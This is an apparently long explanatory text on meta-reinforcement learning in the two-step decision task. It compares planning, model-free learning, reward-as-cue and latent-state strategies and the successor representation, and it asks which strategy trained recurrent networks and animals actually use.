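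Reward favors choices that look planned, as a rough comparison of simple rules shows. In the 2018 design, a player that repeats its first action after every reward and changes it after every failure, regardless of the transition, earns a reward on about 61% of trials. A player that infers from the last outcome which state is more likely to be rewarded, and takes the action that usually leads there, earns one on about 68%. This is a difference of about seven rewards over an episode of 100 trials. Combining evidence from several trials raises the rate a little further, to at most 74%. When the network's random choices happen to match the better rule, the return tends to exceed V, δ is positive, and the update strengthens whatever in the weights produced those choices.

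The better state varies across the many training episodes, so any fixed preference earns reward only half the time on average. The program can therefore raise the network's total reward only by making its choices depend on what has happened in the current episode. If *a* were the better state in every episode, the network could earn the maximum by always choosing A and would have no use for memory. Wang and colleagues describe training as maximizing the sum of rewards over all steps and episodes, which produces a learning procedure fitted to the whole family of tasks.

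This family is less demanding than a bandit. In a bandit, pulling an arm gives the player information about that arm only, so a good player sometimes pulls an arm just to learn about it. Here, one state is good exactly when the other is bad, so an outcome in either state is equally informative about p. The player never has to give up reward to gain information, and the best policy is to choose according to the current p.

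The argument shows that reward favors the interaction, but it gives no reason to expect planning in particular, because two networks that make the same choices collect the same rewards.

### Transition odds that never change

A planner would combine p with the transition odds each time it chose. The expected reward of A in the 2018 design is

0.8 × (0.1 + 0.8p) + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 0.26 + 0.48p

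where the first bracket is the expected reward in *a* and the second the expected reward in *b*. For B it is 0.74 − 0.48p. The transition odds have disappeared into the constants. A network that holds p in its activity can get the value of either action with one multiplication and one addition, or skip values altogether and choose A when p is high. It never needs to represent the chance that A leads to *a*.

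This works because the odds were the same in every episode. Training can store in the weights whatever stays constant across episodes, but the network's activity has to track whatever varies, such as which state gives more reward. If A led mainly to *a* in half the episodes and mainly to *b* in the rest, odds stored in the weights would be wrong half the time. The network would then have to learn from experience within each episode where each action leads and use that knowledge to choose, which is much closer to planning.

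Wang and colleagues had a similar reason to suspect that their 2016 network worked like the commuter. Following Akam and colleagues, they noted that a model-free system with a suitable state representation could produce the same stay probabilities. They expected training on widely varying tasks with some shared structure to produce procedures in "a grey area between model-free and model-based RL". The main text of the 2018 paper is less cautious and treats the behavior as model-based control.

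### Comparing prediction errors

Daw and colleagues had compared activity in the human striatum with the prediction errors of a model-free learner and a planner. As further evidence, Wang and Kurth-Nelson made the same comparison using a network's own prediction errors, which they calculated from its value output at each step.

They then ran two reference algorithms through the same sequence of trials the network had experienced. The model-free one was SARSA(0), the standard model-free learner with λ set to 0. The model-based one was a look-ahead planner. Daw and colleagues' planner values each second-step state by a running average of past rewards. Wang and Kurth-Nelson considered this suboptimal for their task, so their planner tracked the latent state instead, as the probability p that *a* is currently the better state. It updated p after each outcome, using the true structure of the task.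 Its expected reward was 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) in state *a* and 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) in state *b*.

The errors of the two reference algorithms are somewhat correlated, so a simple comparison could mislead. Wang and Kurth-Nelson first regressed the network's errors on the planner's and found an r² of 0.89. They then removed from the model-free errors everything the planner's errors could account for, and tested whether the remainder was related to the network's errors. The r² was 0.00000058, effectively zero. They used 30 episodes from one of the eight networks, and they report that other runs gave very similar results in analyses of this kind.

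This is good evidence that the network's value output does not work like a standard model-free learner, or like the mixture that Daw and colleagues reported in people. It is weaker evidence for look-ahead, because the reference planner and a latent-state strategy both depend on p. If p is 0.9 and later trials are ignored, the planner's estimate for action A is 0.69 before the transition. The estimate rises to 0.82 on reaching *a*, an error of +0.13, and falls to 0.18 on reaching *b*, an error of −0.51. A network with the formula 0.26 + 0.48p in its weights would have the same errors at the same moments, without evaluating either transition before it chose.

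### The claim about prefrontal cortex and dopamine

The theory in the 2018 paper addresses a puzzle in neuroscience. On the standard account, dopamine carries a reward prediction error that changes the strength of connections in the striatum. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, also track recent actions, rewards and the values of options, which looks like a complete, separate learning system. One common answer is that dopamine drives model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex handles model-based learning, but this is hard to reconcile with findings that dopamine responses themselves reflect the structure of a task.

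Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex. They treat the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus as a recurrent network whose inputs include recent actions and rewards. Dopamine slowly adjusts the network's connections by a model-free rule, over a long series of related tasks. This training leads the network's activity to carry out a second, faster learning procedure. If this is right, the prefrontal cortex's part in model-based behavior could itself be a product of model-free learning. The proposal would also explain the structure in dopamine signals, since the expected value used to compute the prediction error comes from the prefrontal network.

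One example is a study in which monkeys looked at targets on the left or right of a screen. Only one target gave juice at a time, and which one did switched now and then. After a monkey saw that one target's reward had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed too, before it had any new experience of that target. A network trained on the same task had the same kind of prediction errors, and its activity at the start of each trial reflected which target was currently rewarded.

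The two-step task and the monkey study were two of six simulations. The others covered choice in proportion to reward, learning rates that adjust to how fast the world changes, Harlow's finding that monkeys get better at learning new pairs of objects, and artificial stimulation of dopamine neurons. The theory also makes two testable predictions. Disrupting brief dopamine signals during initial training should keep model-based behavior from developing, and damage to the prefrontal cortex or the connected parts of the striatum should remove the model-based component from dopamine signals.

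Wang and Kurth-Nelson state that they aimed for qualitative effects and left out much anatomical detail, using a single layer of interconnected units to represent several brain regions. The training rule also differs from learning in the brain. Backpropagation through time computes a separate correction for each weight, whereas a dopamine signal reaches many cells at once and indicates only whether things went better or worse than expected. The simulations show that model-free training can produce a network whose choices look planned, but not that dopamine could train one in the same way. *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (Ji-An and Mattar, 2022) uses the framework for the two-step task and describes the prefrontal cortex as running a model-based algorithm through its dynamics.

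### Adding a memory of past trials

The networks of 2016 and 2018 lose what they have learned when an episode ends and the program resets their activity. If the same situation returns, they have to start again. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, added a long-term store to fix this. At the end of each task the program saves the network's cell state together with a label for the situation. When a similar label appears later, it looks up the closest match and adds the saved cell state back into the current one through a fourth gate, r:

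cₜ = iₜ × zₜ + fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + rₜ × c_saved

The saved state has the same format as the current cell state, so the rest of the network can use it directly. When Ritter and colleagues supplied the saved state as an ordinary input instead, performance in their bandit tasks fell to chance, probably because the many extra numbers made it hard for the network to learn to use its last action and reward.

The network played a two-step task with reminders. The reward probabilities were again 0.9 and 0.1, with a 10% chance of reversing on each trial. Each second-step state came with a barcode, a string of binary digits. In the second half of each run of 100 trials, the first step could show the barcode from an earlier trial. If the network then reached the same state as on that earlier trial, it received the same reward as before. Otherwise the current probabilities applied. A player with a good memory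 should recall the earlier trial, then aim for the same state if it gave a reward and for the other state if it did not.

Ritter and colleagues then fitted a choice model with four components to the network's choices. One model-free and one model-based component learn from the most recent trials, and a second such pair learns from the trial that the barcode refers to. The network used both kinds of recent learning throughout, and on reminder trials it also used model-based learning from the recalled trial. Over ten training runs, it earned more reward than a network without the store. According to Ritter and colleagues, people have the same pattern of weights in this task. In a companion paper, *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues present this as an extension of the 2018 theory, in which a single model-free meta-learner learns to use and coordinate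 several learning algorithms.

The network with a store is closer to people than the 2018 network in that its choices include a model-free component. But the four fitted weights only show which of four calculations best reproduces the choices. As long as the common transitions stay the same, a network could use a fixed rule that maps the state and reward of a recalled trial to an action, and the choice model would count this as model-based. The similarity to people also has a competing explanation. *An Episodic Memory Model Can Account for Reinforcement Learning in Humans* describes a memory-based model that can imitate both people and several reinforcement learning models in the classic two-step task and a variant when only its parameters are changed. Agreement between the network and human choices is therefore not strong evidence that people learn the way the network did.

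Ritter and colleagues also found that the new gate was more open during the reminder trials, when the store was useful. On those trials, it was slightly more open before correct choices than before wrong ones (0.365 against 0.358). They point out that this second difference, though statistically reliable, is very small and that other processes are probably involved.

### Two networks and a cost for complexity

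People in the two-step task usually show a general effect of reward alongside the interaction, while the 2018 networks showed only the interaction. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, proposed a reason why a reward-trained system might have both. Their starting point is the idea that the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the rule and its exceptions. They apply this to an agent's behavior by training it to maximize

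E[R] − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

The agent consists of two recurrent networks of identical design that receive the same inputs. The *default* network proposes a policy π₀. The *control* network can overrule it and produces the final policy π, from which the agent's action comes. E[R] is the expected reward, and λ sets how much the two costs in brackets count against it. (This λ is unrelated to the eligibility parameter.)

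L(π₀) is the complexity of the default network. To apply this cost, the program adds random noise to the default network's activity during training, in a way that is mathematically equivalent to a penalty on any weights that it doesn't need. L(π | π₀) is the cost of overruling the default:

L(π | π₀) = Σ π(a) × log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

If the two policies agree, the penalty is zero. If the default gives two actions equal probability and the control network picks one of them nine times in ten, the penalty is about 0.37. If the default instead picks the other action nine times in ten, the penalty rises to about 1.76. Training therefore favors a control network that overrides the default only where this brings enough extra reward, and a default network that learns whatever regularities are simple enough to be worth storing.

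Moskovitz and colleagues trained this agent on a two-step task in which the transitions also reversed occasionally, with a cue marking each reversal. The reversals prevent a player from relying on one fixed association between actions and states, which widens the gap in complexity between the model-free and model-based patterns. With suitable settings, the two patterns divided cleanly between the networks, with the model-free pattern in the default network's policy and the model-based pattern in the control network's policy, which determined the agent's actions. When they removed the control network, behavior shifted away from the model-based pattern. They compare this with experiments in which disrupting the prefrontal cortex made people's choices less model-based.

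This clean division depended on what they call "carefully-chosen parameterizations". Over most of the settings they tried, the networks had mixed patterns, and either network could show a mainly model-based, mainly model-free or mainly repetitive pattern. They see this as a strength because people and animals also show varied mixtures, and the model accounts for them without a built-in division between two systems. In a separate bandit task, the agent tended to repeat its past actions regardless of reward, as rats do, while an agent trained for reward alone did not.

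The model penalizes complexity, and the simpler pattern takes less information to store, which may explain why a reward-trained system would settle on a mixture. The model's match to people's mixed choices is weak evidence about how people choose, since different settings of the same model produce almost every pattern that the two-step task can show. The removal experiment is a more specific test, but Moskovitz and colleagues do not claim that their two networks correspond to particular brain regions.

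## Simpler strategies that leave the same mark as planning

The main evidence that the networks of 2016 and 2018 plan is the transition-outcome interaction in their choices. In 2015, Akam and colleagues simulated players that never look ahead and found the same interaction in several of them. One was an ordinary model-free learner, and its interaction came from a flaw in the usual analysis. Others used regularities in the task that make looking ahead unnecessary.

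They ran ten sessions of 10,000 trials for each strategy. They gave the planner a learning rate of 0.5 and a β of 5, then fitted the other players' settings to the planner's choices. This kept the players comparable on average, so differences in their behavior would reflect their strategies.

### How a model-free learner produces the interaction

A model-free learner with λ = 1 ignores the transition, so its stay probabilities should depend only on reward. In the original task they very nearly do. In the reduced task, the same learner also showed a clear transition-outcome interaction (p < 10⁻¹⁰), which appeared over a wide range of settings.

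The explanation lies in the learner's action values before the trial starts. A choice is right if the action usually leads to the state that currently gives more reward. When the learner has had plenty of evidence, its two values are far apart and it usually makes the right choice. It is wrong more often when the values are close, or when the randomness of the softmax rule makes it take the lower-valued action. So, on average, the learner already prefers the chosen action more strongly before a right choice than before a wrong one.

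Right and wrong choices also tend to have different results. With the odds of the reduced task, the chances are:

| What follows the choice | After a right choice | After a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.04 |

A rewarded common transition is four times as likely after a right choice as after a wrong one, and so is an unrewarded rare transition. An unrewarded common transition and a rewarded rare one are each four times as likely after a wrong choice. Sorting trials by transition and outcome therefore also partly sorts them by how strongly the learner preferred its action beforehand.

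A simplified example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the learner chooses correctly on 70% of trials. Before a correct choice it values the chosen action at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, and before a wrong choice it values both at 0.5. Its learning rate is 0.5 and β is 5. The choice was correct on 90% of rewarded trials with a common transition, but on only 37% of rewarded trials with a rare one. The learner's average probability of repeating its choice is then 0.87 after a rewarded common transition and 0.82 after a rewarded rare one. Without a reward the order is reversed, with 0.28 after a common transition and 0.36 after a rare one. This is the planner's pattern in a weaker form, although the learner updates its values in the same way after both kinds of transition.

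Two earlier studies had reported that a model-free learner could show an interaction, and suggested that slowly changing reward odds were responsible. Akam and colleagues found a strong interaction even when the odds drifted in steps four times as large as those in the original task. It also appeared when the reward probabilities were fixed at 0.8 for one state and 0.2 for the other. It disappeared when both states gave a reward half the time, because the learner's values then differed only by chance and could not predict what would happen next.

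In the original task the effect was detectable (p = 0.01) but very small, because the transitions and rewards are so noisy that an analyst can infer little from them about the learner's earlier values. Akam and colleagues do not think the effect undermines the published analyses of human choices. The problem is worse in redesigned tasks, where the higher odds that make planning worthwhile also strengthen the effect.

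### Correcting the regression

Smittenaar and colleagues had already suggested a correction in 2013, which is to add a predictor for whether the previous choice was right:

log odds of staying = b₀ + b₁ × reward + b₂ × transition + b₃ × (reward × transition) + b₄ × correct

The experimenter sets the reward odds and so knows which choices were right, even though the player does not. In the example above, the learner stays with probability 0.88 after rewarded right choices and 0.78 after rewarded wrong ones, regardless of the transition. Once the regression includes whether the choice was right, the interaction between reward and transition has no remaining effect.

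In the simulations, the added predictor completely removed the model-free learner's interaction (p = 0.67) but not its reward effect. The planner's interaction remained strong (p < 10⁻¹²), though its coefficient fell by 32.3%. So even for the planner, about a third of the interaction in the standard analysis came from its values at the start of the trial.

A predictor that codes whether each choice was right or wrong removes the artifact when the difference in reward probability between the states is constant. When the reward probabilities drifted, this predictor reduced the artifact but didn't remove it (p < 10⁻³). Akam and colleagues replaced it with the actual difference in reward probability between the state that the chosen action usually leads to and the other state, and the artifact disappeared (p = 0.78). With this correction, a reliable estimate may need more data, because right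 choices and the interaction tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

With the correction, no model-free learner showed a positive interaction at any value of λ. A learner with λ at 0 showed a negative interaction, along with positive effects of reward and of common transitions. A general tendency to repeat choices raised the stay probabilities but didn't change the pattern of either the planner or the model-free learner.

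A planner can also fail the test. Akam and colleagues simulated one that learned the transition odds as it went along, by the rule

P(s′ | a) ← P(s′ | a) + η[X − P(s′ | a)]

where X is 1 if the action led to s′ on this trial and 0 if it did not, and η is a learning rate. With a low η, the player behaved like a planner that knows the odds. With a high η, reward and transition each had a larger effect than their interaction. For instance, if η is 0.75, a single rare transition from A to *b* raises the estimated chance of that transition from 0.2 to 0.8. If the player then finds a reward in *b*, it credits A almost as readily as a model-free learner would. It looks ahead on every trial, but with a poor estimate of where its actions lead.

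The artifact cannot explain the trained networks' behavior. It adds an interaction to a model-free learner's reward effect without removing that effect, whereas the networks of 2016 and 2018 showed an interaction with no general effect of reward. A player that does not plan needs a different strategy to produce that pattern.

### The reward-as-cue strategy

Trials in the two-step task follow one another directly, so when the player chooses, it has information about where the last trial ended and whether that trial was rewarded. A reward in *a* suggests that *a* is currently the better state, which makes A the better action. This inference still holds after the reward odds swap, because rewards then start to appear in the other state.

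The *reward-as-cue strategy* uses this relationship as a fixed rule:

| How the last trial ended | Next choice | Meaning if the transition was common | Meaning if the transition was rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A | Stay | Switch |
| No reward in *a* | B | Switch | Stay |
| Reward in *b* | B | Stay | Switch |
| No reward in *b* | A | Switch | Stay |

The last two columns translate the rule into stay-probability terms. A player that reached *a* by a common transition must have chosen A, so choosing A again counts as staying. If it got there by a rare transition, it had chosen B, so choosing A counts as switching. The rule doesn't use the last action or the transition, yet it produces exactly the pattern that researchers take as the sign of planning.

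Ordinary model-free learning can acquire this strategy. The simulated player treated the four endings as four different situations and kept separate values for A and B in each. After every trial it moved the value of the action it had taken toward the reward it received. For a player that has so far chosen at random, a reward in *a* means that *a* is the better state with probability 0.8. Action A then leads to a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 ≈ 0.61, and action B with probability 0.39. The other three endings favor the action in the table by the same margin. With enough experience the values stop changing, even when the reward odds swap.

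This player learns slowly. When Akam and colleagues fitted it to the planner's choices, the best-fitting learning rate was about 0.003, so each outcome moved a value only about 0.3% of the way toward that outcome. The player can still follow swaps in the reward odds because it applies the same rule to new outcomes, whereas a standard model-free learner has to relearn the values of its actions after every swap.

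The strategy also earns slightly more reward than the tuned model-free learner, though clearly less than the planner. In the reduced task, the outcome points to the better state 80% of the time, whichever state the player visits. The player is therefore right on 80% of trials within a block, and a little less overall because its first choice after each swap is usually wrong. This gives it a reward on about 60% of trials. In the simulations, it reliably outperformed the model-free learners with λ at 0 and at 1. An animal would have some incentive to learn the rule, and would then only have to remember how the last trial ended. Akam and colleagues consider this plausible for highly trained animals, which readily learn to use sights and sounds as cues for what to do next.

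A lagged regression detects this strategy because only the most recent trial has any effect. The corrected regression does not help, because the player's response really depends on the combination of transition and outcome.

### The latent-state strategy

Using only the last outcome wastes the information in earlier ones. The *latent-state strategy* combines the outcomes of many trials, as an optimal player does in the 2018 design.

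The player assumes that the task is always in one of two hidden conditions, with either *a* or *b* as the better state. Its estimate p is again the probability that *a* is currently better, and after each outcome it updates p by Bayes' rule:

p′ = p × Lₐ / [p × Lₐ + (1 − p) × L_b]

Here Lₐ is the probability of that outcome if *a* is the better state, and L_b is its probability if *b* is. The player then allows for the chance ω that the better state has changed before the next trial:

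p ← (1 − ω) × p′ + ω × (1 − p′)

In the reduced task the better state pays with probability 0.8 and the worse one with 0.2. Blocks last 50 trials, so a player that spreads the chance of a swap evenly over the trials would set ω to 1/50, or 0.02. Starting from complete uncertainty, three trials might go as follows:

| Outcome | p before | p after the outcome | p after allowing for a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
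| Reward in *a* | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.788 |
| No reward in *b* | 0.788 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Reward in *b* | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

On the second trial, the player gets no reward in *b*. The probability of this is 0.8 if *a* is the better state and 0.2 if *b* is, so the new estimate is 0.788 × 0.8 / (0.788 × 0.8 + 0.212 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94. The player has become more confident about *a* without going there again. On the third trial it gets a reward in *b*, but it still considers *a* more likely to be the better state.

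The player follows a fixed rule of choosing A if p is above one half and B if it is below. In the simulations it broke this rule on a fraction ε of trials, and the fitted value of ε was 0.188. Akam and colleagues assumed that the player had already learned the rule, so their results show what an experienced player's choices would look like but not how easily an animal could learn the rule.

The latent-state player's choices closely resembled the planner's. They showed the transition-outcome interaction, and in the lagged regression the effects of earlier trials had the same directions as the planner's and also faded smoothly. When each player was tuned to earn as much as possible, their rewards did not differ significantly. The latent-state player has information about the task's structure, including how often rewards occur in the two states and how often those rates swap, but it never uses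 the probability that an action leads to a state.

### Why look-ahead leaves no trace

The resemblance is closer than these simulations suggest. A planner that works from the same estimate p can value each action by a simple formula, as in the 2018 design. With the odds of the reduced task, the values are

Q(A) = 0.32 + 0.36p

Q(B) = 0.68 − 0.36p

The difference between the two actions is

Q(A) − Q(B) = 0.36(2p − 1)

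This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so the planner always prefers the action that the latent-state player's fixed rule selects.

Random variation in the choices doesn't distinguish the two players either. With a softmax rule, the planner takes A with probability 1 / (1 + exp[−0.36β(2p − 1)]). A player that has never represented the transitions could use the rule 1 / (1 + exp[−k(2p − 1)]), where k is a number learned through practice. If β is 5 and k is 1.8, the two probabilities are identical at every value of p, so no number of trials would separate the players. After the first trial in the table above, for example, both would choose A 74% of the time.

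The same is true of a planner that uses running averages of past rewards instead of p. However a player arrives at its values for the two states, look-ahead gives

Q(A) − Q(B) = [P(a | A) − P(a | B)] × [V(a) − V(b)]

With fixed transitions, the first bracket is a constant (0.6 in the reduced task) that only scales the difference between the state values. A player that compares V(a) with V(b) directly and applies a fixed rule will therefore make the same choices as the planner. Look-ahead matters only if the transition odds change, which is why *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which they occasionally reverse.

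The planner and the latent-state player in the 2015 simulations behave slightly differently because they update their estimates differently, not because the planner looks ahead. The planner adjusts only the value of the state it has just visited, using a running average, while the latent-state player treats any outcome as evidence about both states.

Suppose the latent-state player and the planner both start out undecided and find a reward in *a*. On the next trial they either find another reward in *a* or find nothing in *b*. The latent-state player treats these outcomes as equally good evidence for *a*, so p ends at 0.92 in both cases. The planner, with a learning rate of 0.5, values *a* at 0.875 and *b* at 0.5 after the second reward in *a*, and *a* at 0.75 and *b* at 0.25 after finding nothing in *b*. With β at 5, it chooses A with probability 0.75 in the first case and 0.82 in the second.

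The two simulated players also make random choices in different ways. The latent-state player deviates from its preferred action equally often whether p is 0.51 or 0.99, whereas the planner deviates less often when its values are further apart. Neither this difference nor the one in their updating rules is necessarily connected with planning, since a planner could use Bayes' rule and a player with a fixed rule could use running averages and softmax.

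### The reference planner of 2018

The same point applies to the planner that Wang and Kurth-Nelson compared with their network. That planner estimated the latent state, so it did not differ from a latent-state player in the main way that Akam and colleagues' planner did. The close match between its prediction errors and the network's is strong evidence that the network tracks something close to p, whether or not it looks ahead.

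A planner with running averages would have been a slightly different standard of comparison. If the network had matched it less well, that would have been evidence about how the network learns from outcomes, but not about look-ahead.

### Telling the strategies apart by model fitting

Akam and colleagues tested whether model fitting could identify the strategy behind a set of choices. They simulated five players: the planner, the model-free learners with λ = 0 and λ = 1, the reward-as-cue player and the latent-state player. They then fitted all five strategies to each player's choices. On the reduced task every strategy had two free parameters, so they could compare the likelihoods directly without a complexity penalty.

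In every case, the strategy that had produced the choices fitted them best. The planner and the latent-state strategy each fitted the other's data second best, ahead of both model-free learners, as expected from their similarity. The method also worked on the original task. The planner and the latent-state strategy differed only slightly in fit, particularly on the original task, but the differences were highly significant (p < 10⁻⁵).

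The comparison was closer for choices made by the reward-as-cue player, which the latent-state strategy fitted nearly as well as the true one did (p = 0.027). This is probably because the latent-state strategy includes something very like the reward-as-cue rule as a special case. If ω is above 0.16 in the reduced task, the player expects such frequent switches that its estimate p never exceeds 0.8 before a new outcome. A single outcome against the estimate is then always enough to reverse it, so the player's choices depend only on the last trial.

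Akam and colleagues expect model comparison to work less well on real data. Experiments produce far fewer trials than the 100,000 they simulated for each player, a real subject's strategy is unlikely to match any of the fitted models exactly, and subjects may mix strategies. They consider model comparison probably the best way to tell the planner from the latent-state strategy, but conclude that whether the two can be told apart in a particular dataset is an empirical question.

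The derivation above suggests that, even with unlimited data, this comparison only separates running averages from Bayesian updating. It would classify an animal that plans from a Bayesian estimate of the latent state as a latent-state player, and an animal that applies a fixed rule to running averages as a planner. A good fit for the planning model is evidence of planning only if there is independent reason to think that planners use running averages and other players do not.

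### Who is likely to use these strategies

According to Akam and colleagues, people in a typical experiment probably don't use these simpler strategies. The link between where rewards occur and which action is better becomes clear only after the reward odds have changed several times, and participants usually complete about 200 trials, which leaves little time to discover a shortcut. Researchers also train participants to understand how the task works, which encourages them to plan.

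The original task also gives the shortcut weaker evidence to work with. Because its payout chances drift independently within a narrow range, a reward in *a* reveals little about whether A is the better action. In simulations of the reward-as-cue player, the interaction was weak (p = 0.01). The latent-state player had to assume that one state paid with probability 0.625 and the other with 0.375, so a single reward in *a* raised its probability that *a* was the better state from 0.5 to only 0.625. With these settings it still behaved very much like a planner. No strategy earned significantly more than the others, so people gain almost nothing by finding a better method.

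These reasons to think the strategies unlikely become weaker with more practice. Akam and colleagues point to two experiments in which people performed a demanding second task at the same time. The second task interfered with people's apparent planning in one experiment, but not in the other, where people had first had substantial extra training. One explanation is that the training made them faster at planning. Another, which Akam and colleagues suggest, is that it replaced planning with an estimate of the latent state and a fixed response to it, which would require much less effort.

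Animals are more likely candidates, because they often train for a long time before researchers record from their brains. The ability to infer a latent state is also well documented. In simpler tasks where two options occasionally swap their reward odds, people and monkeys learn that there are two conditions and infer which one currently holds. Animals can also combine many pieces of noisy evidence, as when they judge which way most of the dots on a screen are moving. In the two-step task, however, the evidence is the rewards themselves, spread over several trials.

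Researchers continue to use designs that allow these strategies. In *Lasting dynamic effects of the psychedelic 2,5-dimethoxy-4-iodoamphetamine ((±)-DOI) on cognitive flexibility*, for example, 82 mice learned a two-step task in which the reward odds of the two second-step ports repeatedly reversed while the transition odds stayed fixed. The mice's choices reflected both outcomes and transitions, which is consistent with planning, but a mouse could produce the same pattern by learning which side to choose after a reward at the upper or lower port.

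This reasoning applies even more strongly to the 2018 networks. Each one experienced about 25,000 swaps of the reward odds in training and received no instructions that might have encouraged planning. The conditions that make a shortcut unlikely in people were therefore absent, though only examining the trained networks can show which strategy they adopted.

### The successor representation

The successor representation, which appeared earlier in Jensen's grid simulations, is another way to approximate planning. Its stored visit counts form a table M, where the entry M(s, s′) counts expected visits to s′ from s and discounts later ones. To see why the table is useful, let r be the list of rewards in all states and T the table of chances of moving from one state to another under the agent's present policy. As *Reward Bases* sets out, the list of state values is then

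V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

where I is the table that leaves r unchanged. Since M does not depend on r, the agent has correct values for its current policy as soon as it knows the new rewards.

The agent can learn M from experience without working through the sum. Each time it moves from s to s′, it adjusts the row of M for state s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

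Here 1ₛ is a row of zeros with a one for state s. The rule has the same form as a reward prediction error, with visits to states in place of rewards. Flexible, apparently model-based choice seems to involve dopamine and the striatum, which is puzzling because standard planning algorithms do not use the long-run prediction errors that dopamine is thought to carry. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) argued in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that learning M by a similar rule may explain this, since the brain could then use much the same circuits for flexible choice as for habits.

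In the reduced two-step task, the successor representation is equivalent to planning because its stored predictions are the transition probabilities. Each trial ends one step after the first choice, so the expected number of visits to *a* after choosing A is the probability of getting there, 0.8. Leaving discounting aside, the value of A is 0.8 × V(a) + 0.2 × V(b), which is also the planner's formula.

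Planning and the successor representation differ in the original task, where each second-step state has two options. A planner values the state by its better option, while the successor representation weights each option by how often the agent has been choosing it. Suppose the agent has picked option 1 in state *a* nine times out of ten, and the payout chances are now 0.3 for option 1 and 0.7 for option 2. The planner values the state at 0.7. The successor representation gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34 until the agent changes its habits and updates its stored visits. Payout chances in the original task drift slowly, so such large gaps should be uncommon.

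A clearer test changes either the rewards or the transitions, then asks for a choice at a point the subject has not revisited. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes such an experiment. Participants first saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second picture onward, with one change. In the *reward revaluation* condition, the experiment swapped the two rewards. In the *transition revaluation* condition, it swapped the third pictures, and each third picture kept its original reward. Participants then chose between the two opening pictures.

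For example, suppose that picture 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, which gives 10 points, and that picture 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which gives 1 point. After either change, the sequence that starts with picture 2 is the better one. Three kinds of learner would give the following answers:

| Learner | Rewards swapped | Transitions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Picture 1 (wrong) | Picture 1 (wrong) |
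| Successor representation | Picture 2 (right) | Picture 1 (wrong) |
| Planner | Picture 2 (right) | Picture 2 (right) |

The model-free learner has a stored value for picture 1 and no new experience of it, so its preference does not change. The successor representation predicts that picture 1 leads to picture 5 and combines this with the current reward for 5, which works when only the rewards have changed. When the transitions have changed so that picture 1 leads to 6, it still predicts 5, because it has updated its predictions only for pictures 3 and 4. The planner correctly predicts 6 by combining its knowledge that 1 leads to 3 with its new knowledge that 3 leads to 6.

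*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues observed this kind of difficulty with changed transitions in people. Outcome devaluation is a form of reward revaluation, so an animal that passes it might be using stored predictions of states instead of planning. A blocked path in a maze is the spatial equivalent of changed transitions. Russek and colleagues emphasize that the algorithms tested this way differ in kind, not just in how fast they adapt. A planner that has learned about the change can choose correctly on its first attempt, while the alternatives cannot do so until they have had further experience from the starting point.

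Russek and colleagues propose two extensions that relax this limit. In one, the agent updates its table of predictions by a computation at the moment of choice, which brings it closer to ordinary planning. In the other, it updates the table between choices by replaying past experiences. With enough replay after a path has closed, the second agent could choose the detour on its first attempt, because it would have done the necessary computation before returning to the start of the maze.

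## What the trained networks compute

Someone who studies a trained network can read the exact probability it gave to each action and record the activity of every unit, whereas a psychologist who studies a rat sees only which action the rat took on each trial. Researchers have used these measurements to infer which strategy a network has learned, and in the two-step task the results suggest it is the latent-state strategy.

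### Activity after each trial

Ji-An and Mattar trained recurrent networks on the two-step task and studied the geometry of their activity. This kind of analysis treats the activity on one trial as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Trials that leave the network in similar states give nearby points, so the clusters show which past events the network distinguishes.

The points fell into groups according to the second-step state and whether it had given a reward. Within each group they formed a curve, and a point's position along the curve roughly matched the network's action probabilities.

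A latent-state strategy would need much the same information. The last state and outcome are the new evidence, and the position on the curve can summarize everything older. In the 2018 design, for example, let p be the probability that *a* is the better state. After a reward in *a*, p can be anywhere between about 0.22 and 0.97, depending on what came before. Position along a curve is a natural way to represent a single number that varies over such a range.

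The grouping does not depend on the first action. A learner that stores a value for each action must credit each reward to an action, but an estimate of p does not depend on the action, because a reward in *a* is equally good evidence however the player got there. A planner that updates the values of the second-step states can also ignore the last action, so the grouping is evidence against stored action values but not against planning.

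A reward in *a* and a missing reward in *b* change p by the same amount, so a latent-state player doesn't need to distinguish them afterward. The networks still distinguished them, which is presumably why Ji-An and Mattar call the result an "augmented" latent-state representation.

### Four families of models

Ji-An and Mattar then fitted four families of models to the networks' action probabilities: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. Probabilities are more informative than an animal's choices, because a choice looks the same in the data whether the animal made it with probability 0.55 or 0.95. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best, but only the latent-state model predicted probabilities consistent with the networks' own on individual trials.

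The latent-state player and the planner can differ in their preferences after the same rewards. Suppose both start undecided, then find two rewards in *a* followed by two in *b*. With the 2018 odds, the latent-state player's p ends at 0.24, so it prefers B. A planner that keeps a running average for each state has no preference, whatever its learning rate, because it has found two rewards in each state and values them equally. The latent-state player gives more weight to the recent rewards because it uses the fact that only one state is good at a time and that the two sometimes swap.

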